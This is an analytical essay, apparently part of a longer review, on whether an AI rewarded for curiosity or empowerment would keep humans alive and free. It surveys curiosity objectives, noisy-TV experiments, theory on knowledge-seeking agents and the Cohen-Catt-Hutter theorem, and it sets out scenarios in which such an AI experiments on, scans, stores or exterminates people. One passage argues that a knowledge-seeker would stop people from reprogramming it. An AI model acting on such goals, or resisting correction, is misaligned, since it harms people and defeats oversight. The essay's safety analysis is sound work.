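The objection goes back to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the goal of improving how well it compresses its observations, and said that this would lead to science and art. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked about a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. He retold the story in a 2016 talk, published as *AI Alignment* by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argued that when people propose an objective, they picture the attractive ways of satisfying it, while an AI searches through far more options.

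Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection the same year, using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. In Rayhawk's example, a seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. Learning the seed shrinks the record from 2ⁿ bits to about n, so increasing n can make the progress arbitrarily large. Looks published the argument in 2010 in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and examined when it holds.

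It fails for an agent with unlimited computing time, which doesn't need to be told the key. The agent can store the first few hundred bits of the output, along with a short program that tries every key until one reproduces them and then prints the rest. The record is already tiny before the box reveals the key, so the agent gets no reward when it does.

Schmidhuber also suggested a version of C that accounts for computing time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the running time lowers C by one bit. This helps almost as much. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but the logarithm of that is only 128, so knowing the key would save a little over a hundred bits instead of nearly a million. Looks found that the gain for Rayhawk's sequence is at most about log n.

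But both escapes work only if the agent can find and use the program that tries every key. At a trillion trillion keys a second, trying them all would take more than ten million years. Looks points out that Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, which are the agents the box can exploit. The objection therefore applies to any AI somebody could build.

Looks proposed weighting the data so that progress on a pseudorandom sequence would count for nothing, while progress on books or images of human faces would count for something. This might work, although an agent rewarded more for faces could perhaps fill the box with encrypted photographs. If the AI prefers people to boxes because its designers gave human data a higher weight, then curiosity alone was not enough to protect people.

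Looks thanked Schmidhuber for discussing the paper, and Yudkowsky's account does not include Schmidhuber's reply at the Summit. Schmidhuber's 2026 paper with Herrmann does not mention encryption, but it bears on the problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the complaint that their theory ignores what data are about. They answer that content enters through the agent's prior expectations, which the agent refines as it learns which kinds of data are worth studying. That would help against ordinary noise but not against the box, because an agent that had just gained a million bits from one box would have excellent evidence that the next one was worth opening.

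Rewarding information gain instead is a better defence. Revealing the key removes only 128 bits of uncertainty, however long the encrypted message is, so the box can't turn a small secret into an enormous reward. But if the agent is rewarded for learning facts of that kind, the box can still keep supplying reward by producing new secrets, as the coin machine can.

### When people could outbid noise

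Prediction error and exact novelty counts don't reliably reward an agent more for observing people than for observing noise. Filtering observations or grouping situations suitably can change this, but the result then depends on which details are kept. Information gain and learning progress reward an agent for observing a person it is still learning to understand, but not for watching noise such as the flips of a fair coin.

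They can even do so for a long time. Suppose an agent divides its observations among several subjects, and each subject behaves like the bent coin, with kᵢ unknown numbers and nᵢ observations so far. The agent's total learning is about Σ (kᵢ/2) log₂ nᵢ, which is greatest when it divides its observations in proportion to the number of unknowns. If humanity has a thousand times as many unknowns as some moon, it gets a thousand times as many observations. Humanity's share never falls to zero, because every subject becomes less rewarding to study as the agent observes it.

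This is the formulas' most favourable result for Musk's argument, and it depends on the reward from every rival source declining too. If one source gives reward at a constant rate, the agent will give it nearly all its attention once people yield less than that. The coin machine is such a source when the agent is rewarded for information gain that counts particular facts, and the encrypting box is one when the agent is rewarded for compression progress. An AI powerful enough to decide whether humanity survives could easily build either. Its designers would have to rule out manufactured puzzles without also ruling out the things that make individual people worth studying.

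Designers might borrow human judgement. Some researchers already ask language models which tasks are worth learning, on the theory that models trained on human writing reflect a human sense of what is interesting. People do find other people more interesting than encrypted ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because what teaches a human something new may not teach an AI anything. An AI that still followed the human standard would choose subjects because humans care about them, even when it could learn more elsewhere.

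## What curious agents have done in experiments and what is proved about them

The formulas define what a curious agent is rewarded for, but they don't specify how it will behave while earning that reward. We know about its behavior from experiments, nearly all in video games and small simulated worlds, and from a few proofs about ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

### Games without a score

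Designers usually add curiosity to a task reward, to keep an agent exploring until it finds that reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward and ran agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two versions of a maze, a juggling task and a walking robot. In most of these, the agents' only reward was prediction error. They usually computed this error on a simplified version of the screen, because raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

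Many of the agents played well anyway. One that used the action filter from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The Mario agent, after practising on 2,048 copies of the game at once, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suspect the agents did well partly because designers lay out games so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play.

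The agents also had no signal that a game was over, because that signal gives away much of the goal. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will score well even if it gets nothing for breaking bricks. Without the signal, dying only returned the agents to the opening scene. Burda and colleagues write that such an agent avoids death "only if it is boring". The agents did learn to avoid it, because they had seen the opening scene so often that they could predict it.

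The agent preserved only its own life, and only as a way to reach unfamiliar scenes, so this result doesn't show that curious agents protect life in general. If death had led somewhere new, the agent would have had a reason to die. Breakout gives a better idea of how such an agent treats other things. The pattern of bricks gets more complicated as bricks disappear, so the agent gets more reward from a half-ruined wall than from an intact one. It stays alive to keep knocking the wall down, and it tries to avoid the moment when the game puts the wall back.

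### Curious agents with company

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth until one misses. When Burda and colleagues made both players curious, the rallies grew longer until the Pong emulator failed. After a certain number of steps, it starts flashing random background colours and stops responding to the players.

This hardly counts as preserving a partner, because neither player could hurt the other or do without it. The two also shared part of one network, which chose both players' moves as a single joint action, so they were closer to one agent with two paddles. Rallying earned more reward, presumably because a miss brings back a familiar scene, as death does in other games. A wall that returned the ball at less predictable angles might have been just as rewarding. A curious AI that treated people like the second paddle would keep as many of them as the game needed and keep them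 playing, so it would preserve some humans but not leave them free.

In a later experiment, *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) put curious agents in a simulated version of a test that psychologists have used on people. Two players move along a circular line without seeing each other. Each feels a buzz when crossing the other player, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that moves with the other player. Only the other player feels a buzz in return. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other.

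The curiosity reward in the simulation was highest when something contradicted a confident prediction. Another learning agent should do this more often than a fixed object, yet curiosity alone produced no preference for the other player. The agents came to prefer each other when Fernando and colleagues used rewards for mutual understanding, such as a reward for imitating the other player and being imitated. The simulation is tiny, and a partner that can only move left, move right or stay put offers little to learn, so a human might interest an agent more. Still, Musk's argument depends on curiosity drawing an AI towards other minds, and in this simulation the designers had to reward the interaction itself.

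Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a curious agent could either harm another agent or spare it. The bosses that the Mario agent defeated were scripted obstacles, and beating them opened the way to new scenes. Research on dangerous exploration mostly concerns danger to the explorer. Mantiuk and colleagues also tried adding the agent's own empowerment to its reward for information gain in their lava-and-ice world, where the agent was alone on the grid. The combined agent still explored most of the grid, but it avoided places where it lost control once it had recognised them, so it made more discoveries per death. The benefit was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own picture of the world from pixels.

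Researchers have begun to ask language models related questions. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown would reduce safety, and scores a model by how often the model chooses to explore. Such a test could show whether a model says it would give up safety for knowledge, but not how an agent would act over months with a living partner it has nearly finished studying, which is the case that matters for the dispute.

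### Noisy televisions since 2018

None of the games had trapped the 2018 agents with pure randomness, so Burda and colleagues tested whether it could in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Without a source of randomness in the maze, agents with only the task reward never found it, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. Without the outside reward in the last room, these curious agents would have had less reason to leave the television.

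*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding learning progress. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update, and the agent's reward is that estimated error minus the current one. On static, the two errors are the same on average, so the agent stops being rewarded for watching it.

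They tested this on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that agents visited under four of the rewards.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
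| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with the action filter | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The action filter did worst, as expected when the agent itself controls the source of the noise. The noise hurt the learning-progress agent least, though two of the others explored more without it. In a version of Space Invaders where idling filled the screen with a random photograph, the learning-progress agent's score fell by 3.9%, while the method that had done best in the game without photographs lost its entire score.

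Other designs also cope with static. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) covered every square of a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent with a set goal to one that also received a novelty reward from Random Network Distillation. The agent with the novelty reward spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of the situations in that world, against 36% for the other agent, but many of those situations differed only in what was on the screen.

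Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem. Measuring learning progress is also a practical problem. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), it requires testing the improved predictor on events it has already seen. Some networks, such as language models, can adapt to their input without changing their weights, but their prediction errors do not in general provide this measurement.

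Even a complete fix would only partly help Musk's argument. The televisions in these experiments show random pixels, numbers or photographs, which contain nothing to learn. An agent that ignores them has one less reason to neglect people. But none of the experiments included a distraction that keeps supplying something to learn, such as the encrypting box or the machine that stamps out bent coins.

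### Ideal knowledge-seekers

Theorists study curiosity without these engineering troubles by imagining an agent that considers every world a computer program could generate. It gives simpler programs more weight and discards those that its observations contradict. Nobody could build such an agent, because the calculation would never finish, but theorists can prove things about what it would do. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* defines one whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It chooses the actions it expects to rule out the most candidate worlds.

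Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked whether such an agent would prefer fantasy to the real world. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with anything it likes, and compared four ideal agents:

- An agent that wants reward sets its reward signal to the maximum.
- An agent with a goal feeds itself the observations that would mean it had succeeded.
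- An agent that wants to predict correctly feeds itself something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeker soon gives the box up, because the output of a program it wrote itself can't tell it anything further about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as full theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument answers one worry about curious AI, that it would occupy itself with invented data and ignore the real world. But an agent that is interested in every part of its environment has no special interest in people, and it may learn about them by taking them apart.

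They also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeker then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can keep giving itself the maximum reward as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeker doesn't behave this way, because staying alive doesn't teach it anything by itself. But it still has to stop anyone from changing it in ways that would end its learning. People who can reprogram a curious AI are therefore a risk to it, even though it can also learn by studying them.

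An early knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, so noise distracts it in a world with true randomness, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this by having the agent maximise expected information gain. They proved that their agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

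These results partly support Musk's side. An AI that can work out what would happen if it killed everyone doesn't need to do it to find out. An agent that avoids traps also considers what an action would stop it from learning later. But a trap is a place the agent itself can't leave, so an AI that had destroyed humanity would not be in one if it could still study the rest of the galaxy.

### Irreversible choices

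In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) point out another gap in the 2013 guarantee. It covers what the agent can predict from the position it has already reached, but not the opportunities it has already lost. An information-seeker that had wiped out humanity could satisfy the guarantee by correctly predicting the results of every action still open to it, without ever learning what people would have gone on to do.

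Viteri and colleagues asked which curiosity rewards lead an agent to take an opportunity that comes only once. They imagined a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two modes permanently. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps flashing digits and colours that respond to the agent's buttons, but the agent already knows the rule behind them.

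An agent maximising surprise provably always chooses play. So does one maximising its own empowerment, because the buttons keep working, and so does one maximising a novelty bonus over a long enough period. All three permanently give up the informative option for a display that teaches them nothing. An agent maximising information gain chooses inspection if it values earlier information more than later information. If it values both equally and has unlimited time, it is indifferent, because watching for the alarm will eventually bring it the same average total of 2 bits.

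Other rewards for changing one's beliefs can go wrong in another way, by leading an agent to learn less than it could. One such reward adds up how far each probability moves. Suppose an agent can either learn the results of four coin flips at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Learning all four together moves the probability of the correct sequence from 1/16 to 1 and those of the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total reward of 1.875. Learning a single flip rules out half of the remaining sequences and always gives a reward of exactly 1, so the agent gets 3 for learning three flips separately and chooses that option.

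Destroying humanity would be a permanent choice like the one at startup, and of these rewards, information gain gives the best reason not to make it. But the example makes preservation look easier to justify than it would be. An agent that inspects can still generate the display's outputs from the known rule, so it gives up nothing it could have learned by playing. An AI that kept the Earth for humans would give up whatever it could have learned by using the Earth for something else.

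### The theorem about trying everything

The best-known negative result about exploration comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. An agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet this standard by doing as well as possible from inside the pit. Cohen and colleagues proved that any asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

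The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button a hundred times and plans never to press it again. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the next press brings the highest possible reward forever. If the agent never presses again, it can't tell whether it is in that world, and if it is, it will do worse than it could for the rest of time. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to press again. The same reasoning applies after every later press, and to every other plan that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out.

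If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, an agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 attempts.

The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly the highest reward forever. If there were one, the agent could find it and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that, for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, the result holds even without this assumption.

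The theorem holds for any event that someone could define from the agent's history of actions and observations, including but not limited to the agent's own destruction. Either the event happens, or the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to cause it. If the event is the death of the last human, either humanity dies out or it ends up beyond the agent's power to destroy. The theorem does not single humans out for harm, since it applies equally to pleasant events, such as the agent building people a paradise, but extinction would be permanent.

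How much this matters for a curious AI depends on whether the AI would have the guarantee. Despite its title, the paper by Cohen and colleagues is about agents that seek outside rewards and explore to earn more of them, so the theorem does not directly cover an agent that wants only information. The theorem also puts no limit on when the danger would arrive, which could be in a year or in a trillion years. And some agents lack the guarantee, such as AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable worlds and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

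Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor, who could be human, make the next decision. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and it asks less often over time because there is only a finite amount to learn. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes a growing body of similar work, in which an agent facing errors it could never repair either asks a mentor or takes an action known to be safe. Mentee is still curious in a sense, since when it asks depends on how much it expects to learn. But if it explores without killing anyone, that is because its mentor would not kill anyone, and Cohen and colleagues stress that the mentor must be someone who can be trusted not to cause the disaster in question.

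## The case that a curious AI would not keep living humans, and the replies

No experiment has let a curious agent choose between harming another agent and sparing it, so critics of Musk's plan argue from the objective. They assume the AI values learning above everything else and ask what it would do with people. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies.

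### Experiments on people

Musk says he wants an age of plenty, and Alexander asks why a curious AI would provide one. It might find suffering more informative than flourishing, or learn most by keeping people in tanks and poking at them. Even an AI that wanted to study flourishing would have no reason to keep it going once it had the results. Similarly, scientists have occasionally set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

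The best reply is that interference distorts the data, because an AI that studies people in a tank learns only how people behave in tanks, not how a civilisation develops when left alone.

That is a reason to leave one population alone, but not everyone. The undisturbed people could serve as the control group for experiments on everyone else. People alive today would also make a poor control group because they know about the AI. To learn how humans behave when they have never heard of a superintelligence, the AI would have to raise a new population without telling them that it exists.

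### Scans and simulations

Alexander also doubts that studying an intact society is efficient. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then simulate humans in any situation. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might settle for those, with simulated people like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are only bundles of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run its simulations and then take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

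Defenders of the curiosity argument can reply that a simulated copy might not be conscious, or might not be the same person as the original. Such a difference would be extremely important to the original person, but it would give a purely curious AI a reason to keep that person alive only if it affected what the AI could learn.

The answer is stronger if the copies lose information, as crude simulations certainly do. Running a program that an AI wrote from its own theory of human beings can show what the theory implies but not where it is wrong. Ring and Orseau's ideal knowledge-seeker gave up its delusion box for the same reason. So a curious AI would want some real people to check its simulations against.

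A curious AI might not want to keep many humans. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure what share of a population does something to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million narrows that to about 0.1. These margins are almost the same for a population of eight billion as for one of eighty million. But samples miss very unusual people and anything that happens only when billions of people trade and argue with each other, so an AI interested in civilisation would need far more people than one interested in psychology.

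Detailed scans are a harder objection to answer than crude simulations. A scan contains information from a real brain, and running it could surprise the AI much as talking to the person would. Whether scans can ever be that good is an open question. If they can, the AI could keep getting new ideas from humanity without any living humans.

### More interesting substitutes

Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of human flourishing, the AI might think sentient lizard-people sounded more interesting. Musk later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in 2026, that robots would be less interesting than humans because robots are all the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026), replies that an AI could make its robots different from each other. He also objects that Musk keeps comparing humanity with rocks, when an AI that maximised interest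 would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same energy.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence might build other minds to study, and that under almost any set of values the most fascinating minds possible would not be human. Schmidhuber comes close to conceding this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), where he said that AIs would get their most interesting information from other AIs.

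There are two good replies. First, an AI that designs lizard-people already knows their design, but it did not control the four billion years of evolution that produced humans. It can therefore learn things about the outside world from humans that it can't learn from its own creations, although the lizard-people's later history would still be new to it. Second, the AI could have both by putting the lizard-people on another planet. The strength of this second reply depends on how much the AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone.

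Alexander imagines that the hardest thing to predict about humans turns out to be how their fingerprints form, and that their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people on nutrient sludge. An AI rewarded for learning every particular fact might well grow the trillion fingers, since each has a new print, but one rewarded only for learning general laws would stop once it knew how skin forms ridges.

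Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that general intelligences, human and artificial, may eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting, but say nobody can assume today's language models are already close to it. Musk's argument requires this convergence, and it also requires the shared idea to favour people living ordinary lives over people in unusual experiments.

One of Mowshowitz's objections applies to only some kinds of curiosity. Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz answers that this is easiest to know if humanity goes nowhere. An AI that wanted to end up with no unanswered questions could do so by removing whatever raised them. But an AI rewarded for information gain would learn almost nothing by killing everyone, because it would know the result beforehand. Musk talks about both curiosity and understanding,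 and the objection is a good reason not to treat them as the same goal.

### The efficiency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think that every argument of this kind goes wrong in the same way. Their example is symmetry, because words like "truth" and "beauty" sound so pleasant that people stop checking the argument. Somebody could argue that an AI that loves symmetry would protect humans because they have matching left and right sides and make huge numbers of car wheels.

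The first problem is that the atoms in a human body could form something much more symmetrical. Even if the AI had a peculiar idea of symmetry that ranked humans highest, the humans alive now would not be the most symmetrical ones possible, so it would clone the best one or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them walk around, since it could store more of them in less space.

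Farming has already gone through these stages. Breeders have produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some of the birds can't walk, and cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their own mates. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows, and if people get good at it, there will be far fewer cows.

According to the argument, a curious AI would have no reason to keep any humans, because other arrangements of atoms would serve its curiosity better. Even if it did want humans, it could clone or engineer them, so it would have no reason to keep the present population. It would also have no reason to leave anyone free, because storing people would take few resources. Defenders of a curious AI have to answer all three points to show that people would stay alive and free.

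Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument applies equally to truth-seeking. That overstates it, because information differs from eggs and symmetry. An egg farmer wants every hen to do the same thing, but a learner gets little from a second copy of something it already understands. A curious AI therefore has a reason to avoid keeping identical people in identical cages. It would probably want variety, and people with some freedom of movement do more varied things than people in storage.

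Still, the AI could get more variety than free people provide by engineering new kinds of people or putting ordinary ones in situations that no free person would choose, which leads back to Alexander's tanks. A zoo or a laboratory is therefore a better comparison than a battery farm, but the people inside would be only modestly better off.

### How long would its interest last?

A small model can show what the argument about losing interest depends on. Suppose that, for each unit of resources it spends on living humans, an AI learns

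h(t) = a/(1 + t/T)

bits a year, where t is the number of years it has been studying them. It starts at a bits a year, and after T years the rate has fallen by half. Its best alternative always yields b bits a year for the same resources. It should switch when the two are equal. That happens when 1 + t/T = a/b, so the switching time is

t = T(a/b − 1)

If humans start out a hundred times as informative as the alternative and T is 10 years, the AI switches after 10 × 99 = 990 years. In the first 90 years, it learns half of what it will ever learn from them.

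In the model, all the resources move at once. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar jump in If Anyone Builds It. An AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. This AI isn't curious for its own sake, but the example shows that we can infer little from a very long period of exploration about what an AI will do afterwards.

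The curve falls roughly as 1/t, as the bent coin's yield did. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) show in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that this is the general pattern for sources described by a fixed number of parameters. Richer sources can follow a power law, in which the information grows as a fractional power of time. According to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, English text follows such a power law, both in Claude Shannon's experiment with human readers and in later analyses of large collections of writing.

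That is good evidence that people are a much richer source of information than a bent coin, so the AI would keep them for much longer. If the information grew with the square root of time, the yield would be a/√(1 + t/T), and the AI would switch at time T((a/b)² − 1). With the same numbers, that is 99,990 years instead of 990. The AI would still switch eventually, because the yield falls towards zero.

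The reply that humans keep producing new things amounts to saying that the yield never falls to zero. Suppose new music, science and gossip always supply at least c bits a year:

h(t) = c + (a − c)/(1 + t/T)

If c is less than b, the AI switches at t = T(a − b)/(b − c). If c is equal to b or greater, it never switches. With the same a and T as before, the results are:

| Lasting yield from humans, c | When the AI switches |
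|---|---|
| 0 | after 990 years |
| half of b | after 1,980 years |
| 90% of b | after 9,900 years |
| 99% of b | after 99,000 years |
| b or more | never |

So even if humans remain interesting forever, the AI will keep them only if what they produce each year teaches it at least as much as the best other use of the same resources. And b may rise, because an AI that wants to learn will look for better things to study. If humans permanently supplied twice the original b, but the alternative improved by 1% a year, the AI would switch after about 193 years. Human inventiveness could grow too, and the outcome would then depend on which grows faster.

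Simulations are another alternative to living humans. If a copy supplied 90% of the information a living person does for 1% of the resources, it would yield 90 times as much information per unit of resources, so the AI would switch as soon as it could make copies. Human creativity would be a reason to keep living humans only if copies couldn't be creative using fewer resources.

The model assumes an alternative that never runs out, such as the coin machine or the encrypting box. Musk's defenders should therefore dispute the constant b by showing that a curious AI could not build one or would get no reward from it.

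The model also assumes too smooth a pace of discovery, since discoveries tend to come in jumps. An AI that followed Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule and judged people by how recently they had taught it something might give up on them during a century with few discoveries, long before the average yield fell to b. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that a breakthrough after a long period without one is possible, though rare.

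### The Earth is a small expense

Perhaps the AI could keep people even after losing most of its interest in them, because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The Redwood Research notes estimate that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) replies by comparing Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky and Soares add an everyday example in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You could easily keep a pile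 of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't.

This answer is convincing for an AI with no interest in people, but a curious AI has some, so it is more like a billionaire who likes the cookie you are selling. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault will pay you $77 for a cookie only if he can't get one as good for less elsewhere. The switching model gives the same result. The AI's total resources don't appear in the formula, so it does better by moving even its last billionth to whatever it can learn more from.

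A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that valuing something slightly doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and doesn't care about variety, won't give 1% of the pantry to apples. The notes' author replied that by a small motivation he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that people often behave this way. For example, even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans at all, because it wouldn't care that they were using the matter first. The same seems true of an AI that only wants the largest possible total of bits.

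If learning has diminishing returns, the fact that humans need few resources does strengthen the case for keeping them. An AI that had already studied a billion solar systems might learn almost nothing from the materials of one more, so learning a few bits a year from humans could justify the resources they use. This is the best version of the reply, and it is plausible for an AI that studies nature but much less plausible for one that can make new puzzles at a constant rate.

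It also assumes a patient AI. The Redwood Research notes list impatience among the reasons why a small motivation might not be enough. If an AI valued next year's information 1% less than this year's, delaying everything by a month to wait for humans would reduce the total value by about a twelfth of 1%, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Designers of learning agents often build in some impatience. In the earlier example of the machine with the alarm, impatience made an information-seeking agent choose to learn something before the chance disappeared.

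The argument that humans take few resources to preserve also favours preserving them in the way that takes the fewest. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that keeping eight billion human bodies running takes 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. The Earth receives more than 200,000 times as much power from the Sun. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, so the gap is smaller in practice, but an AI that wanted only living humans could still feed them and keep most of the sunlight for other uses. It would spare that sunlight only if it also valued forests, weather and room to move.

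### Extinction is permanent

An AI that destroys humanity can't resume studying it later, as it could with a star it had merely stopped studying. A commenter on the LessWrong post *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment* argued that an AI maximising its rate of learning would tend to avoid destroying complex systems it had trouble predicting, and that intelligent life fits this description best. The same commenter worried that the AI might interfere with us to see what happened, or discover we were interesting only after it had destroyed us.

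A careful AI would allow for the second possibility. In the model, the option value of keeping humans effectively adds to c, and the AI keeps them if the total reaches b.

That value would be largest at the start, but that may also be when the AI would lose the most by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI begins on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the ground into probes. Meanwhile, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. An AI that could quickly move its industry into space would lose less by waiting, so the reply is strongest if leaving Earth is easy.

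Irreversibility is also a reason for people not to choose this objective. Alexander argues that if Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. If he made curiosity its goal from the beginning, he could not undo that decision. This objection applies even to an AI that might spare humanity to keep its own options open.

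### Would anything short of care protect people?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same farms to argue that only an AI that cares about people will keep them alive and well. A farmer who wants to produce cheap eggs has no reason to treat hens well, and conditions improve only when someone with some power cares about the hens directly.

The answer on fascination in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that an AI might keep traces of humanity by preserving brains in amber, storing a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, or occasionally running emulations of humans in a controlled setting. The most plausible story it offers in which humans go on living is that the AI's probes meet aliens who buy a copy of the record and run the digital humans in a zoo, though it would then be debatable whether everyone had really died.

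The claim that "only care protects people" is too strong if it is about survival alone. An AI that needed real people to check its simulations would keep some of them without caring about them. The Redwood Research notes mention that an AI that doesn't care about humans might also keep them alive because aliens or other powerful beings who do care give it something in return.

The replies best support the less demanding outcomes, such as keeping records of humans. Almost any AI that values learning has a reason to keep these, since they take up little space and might answer a later question. The need for a living sample and the permanence of extinction are fairly good reasons to keep some humans alive too, at least for a time. One commenter on *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment* thought curiosity might achieve alignment in the technical sense that at least one human would remain alive.

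To argue that a curious AI would keep the whole population, defenders must show that billions of people would produce discoveries that a smaller group or a set of copies could not, and that those discoveries would be worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the Earth. This could be true, but nobody has shown it, and the AI's growing ability to make alternatives to living humans counts against it.

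The only argument that a curious AI would leave people free is that it would want to observe them undisturbed, and by the same reasoning it would not intervene in a famine. None of the replies gives the AI a reason to prefer happy people to miserable ones, except when the happy ones are more informative. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan. If an AI also cared about people, its curiosity might make it better at finding out what they need.

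## Whether an agent that seeks its own empowerment would keep humans

A curious AI may lose interest in people once it understands them, but a reward for control can last. An AI that maximises its own empowerment would therefore have a lasting reason to keep anyone who gave it control that it couldn't get elsewhere and to get rid of anyone who limited what it could do.

### Empowerment in bits

Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for what sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a bank account have in common. Their answer was that each gives its owner more options. To measure options, they used channel capacity, which is the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver. The agent sends information by acting, and receives it through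 its own sensors some steps later:

E = max I(A;S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses after the last of them, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions.

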